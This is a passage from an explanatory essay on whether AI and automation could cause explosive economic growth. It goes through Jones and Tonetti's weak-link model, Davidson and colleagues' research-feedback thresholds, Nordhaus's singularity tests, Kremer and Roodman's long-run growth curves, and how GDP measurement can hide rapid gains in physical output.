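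These calculations leave out what the replaced workers do next. In the 19% case in the table, a third of GDP pays for cognitive work, a third for other work and a third for capital (machines and buildings). If all the office workers moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be about 48%. Today's 2% also leaves out uses of software that people cannot yet afford or imagine. The estimate is a good argument against the idea that unlimited code means unlimited wealth, but it does not cover AI that also designs better robots or medicines.

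### How automation has contributed to growth

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much of past growth came from automation. A firm usually replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost about the same, so the switch saves almost nothing. The benefit comes later, because the machine improves faster than the worker would have.

For US private businesses from 1950 to 2023, they split the growth of total factor productivity into two parts:

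productivity growth = general improvement + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people improve at theirs. With the March figures, growth comes to −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%, or about 1.2% a year, so nearly all of it came from machines. If businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, while existing kinds of machines kept improving, at least 87% of that growth would have been lost. Even enormous improvements in the machines of 1950 would have done little as long as people still had to do everything else.

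The measure of automation is the least reliable part of this analysis. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how many of those tasks machines did in each decade. The answers imply that the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, with machines taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called these estimates the "weak link" in their own results. Their concern was justified, because if the true automation rate was half as high, the lowest estimate of the machines' lead drops from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and automation no longer has to explain much of the growth.

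### Slow and fast automation

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. New ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks, output rises, and a fixed share of the extra output pays for research. The strength of the loop is

Φ = (1/β) × (θ_L + θ_K × s/(1−s))

β is about 3, the estimate for the whole US economy from Bloom and colleagues. θ_L and θ_K are the percentages by which people and machines improve when the stock of ideas grows by 1%, and s is capital's long-run share of income, about 36%. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1.

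Jones and Tonetti set θ_L at 0.5 and try two values of θ_K. If machines improve as fast as they have in US business as a whole, θ_K is 4.13 and Φ is (0.5 + 4.13 × 0.57) / 3, or 0.95. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, θ_K is 9.96 and Φ is about 2.06.

In the March draft's slower case, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. Jones's slides for a talk in May raise these figures to 2.6% and 15%. A Φ of 0.95 is so close to the threshold that growth would eventually reach 19% a year if the population kept growing by 1% a year. If the population stopped growing, economic growth would fade.

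Jones calls the faster case "Moore's Law everywhere". In the May figures, growth reaches 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040, when people are about three times as rich as they would have been at 2% growth. In the March draft, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If some do, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve in the model. The faster case starts with 4.7% growth around 2020, more than double the real rate, so its dates are probably too early even if the rest of the model is right.

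*AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of Jones's essay, discloses that Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026. The company approached him only after he had finished the essay.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that hardly anything in the January version of the model is specific to AI. A single stock of ideas improves every kind of work, so researchers cannot concentrate on the tasks that hold everything else back. Better AI also cannot speed up AI research in particular. Because slow-growing human labour limits output in the model, Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment.

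The point about digital workers is the strongest, because the historical data come from a period when no machine could do a wide range of office work. Those data already include some research aimed at weak links, since companies have always had a reason to automate their most expensive tasks, but they cannot show the effect of machines that can do such a range of work.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that if general-purpose robots can match ordinary workers by about 2030, the remaining weak links will be things like energy, and growth could reach at least 30% a year by 2040. The essay relies on how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete is growing, and assumes that physical work will follow the same trend. So far there is little evidence for that assumption, since robots in 2026 could fold laundry but not run a building site.

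### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

William Nordhaus, the economist who compiled the long data series on computing, searched national statistics for signs that growth was about to explode. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* appeared as a working paper in 2015 and in a journal in 2021. Nordhaus reasoned that if information technology could replace everything else, then well before growth exploded, productivity growth should speed up, capital's share of income should rise towards 100%, and information technology should take a growing share of spending and investment. Most of the tests were negative, and Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near.

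Newer figures still give no clear sign of a singularity. In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of US business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. A rise is consistent with an approaching singularity, but at that pace the share would take about another 150 years to reach 100%. The share of income that goes to computers is falling, whereas Nordhaus's theory predicts a rise before a singularity.

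The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimates US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. One good year is weak evidence because productivity figures are noisy. Brynjolfsson also co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

AI passes one of Nordhaus's tests. Korinek and McKelvey, in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US spending on computing power for AI grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, an industry that started at 1% of GDP would be as large as the whole economy in a little over five years, unless the economy sped up too. So within a few years, either spending growth has to slow sharply or GDP has to grow much faster. The other tests might take decades to resolve.

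### Research fields that speed each other up

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) starts from research instead of total output. Its model has a technological feedback loop, in which progress in one field makes researchers in other fields more productive. Better chips, for example, run more AI researchers, who then improve both software and chips. The model also has an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

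A simplified version of the condition is

r_S × f_S + r_H × f_H + E > 1

Here r_S and r_H are the returns to research in software and hardware, f_S and f_H are the shares of each field's research tasks that AI has taken over, and E is the strength of the economic loop. The historical estimates suggest that r_S is about 1 and r_H is about 5.

To estimate E, suppose AI does a share f of the tasks in general research and in production. A 1% increase in AI work then raises output directly by f%. It also improves technology outside computing by about f/3%, because β for that technology is about 3. Some of the extra output goes into ordinary machines and buildings, which multiplies the total effect by about 1.5. E is therefore roughly 1.33 × 1.5 × f, or 2f.

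This is enough to check the thresholds that Davidson and colleagues report:

| Where AI takes over tasks | Share needed | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | 100%, exactly at the edge | 1 × 1.00 = 1.00 |
| Hardware research only | 20% | 5 × 0.20 = 1.00 |
| Software and hardware research | 17% | (1 + 5) × 0.17 = 1.02 |
| The whole economy | 13% | (1 + 5 + 2) × 0.13 = 1.04 |

The thresholds are low mainly because the figure for hardware is 5, which may be too high for research done by AI. If the true figure were 2, AI would have to do half of hardware research to reach the threshold in that field, and 20% of all tasks to reach the threshold for the whole economy.

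Growth takes time to speed up after the loop crosses a threshold. If AI did 21% of hardware research, the loop would have a strength of 1.05, and the acceleration would take a long time to become noticeable. Davidson and colleagues therefore also simulate a stronger case, based on recent trends in AI, in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in every other sector. The model then reaches a singularity within six years. In the simplified condition, the strength is 1 + 0.05 × 7, or 1.35. Without the 5% in other sectors, it would be exactly 1.

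The six years are hard to reconcile with how long it takes to build things. At the pace of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, hardware could go through only two or three generations in that time. Trammell's point that huge numbers of AI researchers could get in one another's way applies here too.

### What happens to the loop when tasks are weak links

The simplified condition treats the importance of AI's share of the work as fixed, which is correct only when σ is 1. When σ is lower, the tasks AI has taken over matter less as AI gets better at them, because the remaining human tasks limit the pace of research.

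Suppose AI does 20% of hardware research, measured by cost, and σ is 0.3. At first, 1% more AI work produces 0.2% more research. Once AI work is ten times as plentiful, another 1% produces only about 0.001% more research. The strength of the hardware loop falls from 1 to about 0.006, and the acceleration stops almost immediately.

The loop can keep going only if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough to make up for this. Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines have taken over the last weak links.

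### Why the two papers disagree

The biggest difference is how fast machines take over human work. In Jones and Tonetti's historical data, machines take over about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year, so half of those tasks would still need people after 35 years. Even in the computer industry, the rate is only about 4%. Davidson and colleagues' six-year simulation assumes that AI has already taken over all software research. The simulation estimates what would follow, but does not forecast when AI will reach that point.

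The papers also group ideas differently. Jones and Tonetti put all research into one stock of ideas with a β of 3, so progress in chips is averaged with progress in farming and retail. Davidson and colleagues keep the fields separate, which lets a few fields with high returns accelerate and speed up the others. This is more realistic, given how unevenly technologies have improved, but it makes the result depend heavily on a few uncertain values of r.

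The gain from automation also depends on whether displaced workers can do the work that stays human. Suppose people start out doing every task, and machines become infinitely good at 95% of them. With σ at 0.3, output rises about 3.6-fold if the replaced workers stay idle, and about 72-fold if all of them can move to the remaining 5%. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that might stay human for decades include running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and caring for a confused patient at night. Many office workers could learn some of these jobs, but it would take time.

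More evidence supports the slower view for the next decade or so. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4% to 5% is more reasonable, which would be more than double the usual rate. Several people in the AI industry expect much more. Dario Amodei has suggested 10% to 15% a year, and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic advises people to prepare for an economy that doubles in size during the 2030s, perhaps repeatedly.

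Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, and the disagreement over such long periods is smaller than it looks. Jones also expects AI to change the world more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. If machines eventually learn to do nearly everything, both models allow growth far faster than any on record.

### Did world growth accelerate in the past?

Economic growth of two per cent a year has been normal only for the last century and a half. For most of history, economies grew too slowly for anyone to notice in a lifetime. Some researchers therefore see the recent steady growth as a pause in a much longer acceleration.

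In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation that covers a million years. More people have more ideas, and better technology lets the same land feed more people. If each person is equally likely to invent something, technology improves at a rate proportional to the population P. As long as extra food leads to extra people, population grows at that rate too:

dP/dt = kP²

This is the growth equation with an exponent of 2, so it has a finite-time singularity. Kremer found that the population growth rate had risen roughly in line with population until recently. He also used a natural experiment, in which rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and from one another. By 1500, the larger regions, which could support more people, had more advanced technology.

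In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a similar curve to estimates of world output over about 12,000 years. His model included random shocks, so it gave a range of possible futures instead of one. In the median case, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the model was incomplete, but also as a reason not to dismiss explosive growth just because it sounds absurd.

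The recent data fit such curves badly. With a growth exponent of 1.5, world output would have had to grow about 7% in 2019 to be on course for a singularity in 2047. It grew about 3%, no faster than half a century earlier. The oldest figures are also little better than guesses. The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that they do not show a steady acceleration before the industrial revolution, and that one large change around 1800 could explain most of the pattern.

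Kremer's mechanism also stopped working because people began to have fewer children as they became richer, so higher output no longer produced more inventors. AI could restore the link between output and the number of researchers, because a richer economy can build more computers and run more AI researchers on them. The historical record supports this idea to the extent that larger populations produced more ideas. It doesn't provide a useful date for a singularity, as the failed forecast of an infinite population in 2026 shows.

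### When output explodes but GDP does not

Physical production could double every year without GDP doubling too. Statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending, and that share can shrink when the product becomes cheap.

Suppose manufactured goods make up 20% of spending and their quantity doubles every year, while everything else grows by 2%. GDP then grows by about 17% in the first year. If the goods become so cheap that they make up only 2% of spending, the same doubling gives GDP growth of about 3.4%. Baumol's cost disease therefore also appears in the way economists measure growth.

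In AI, output adjusted for quality is already growing far faster than spending on computing power. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that this output grew more than 21-fold a year in the US. Spending on computing power grew about 2.4-fold. Of the two, only spending is close to what GDP measures.

Robot-run factories could be different, because much of their output would go into building more factories. In Binder's calculations for a fully automated economy, machinery and construction make up more than a third of output. If investors kept buying everything the factories could produce, the factories' share of spending would not shrink, and GDP could grow almost as fast as physical production. Once people wanted to consume what the factories made possible, the slow services would limit growth again.

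GDP can also rise before AI has made anyone more productive. When a company builds a data centre, the construction counts towards GDP straight away, whether or not the computers turn out to be useful. The Decoder points out that this spending could account for much of the strong US growth that Brynjolfsson attributes to AI.

Some of the most valuable results might hardly appear in GDP. Conversable Economist suggests that better health could matter more to people than AI's effect on economic growth. A cheap pill that replaced years of expensive hospital care could lower measured GDP at first, even though its users would live longer.
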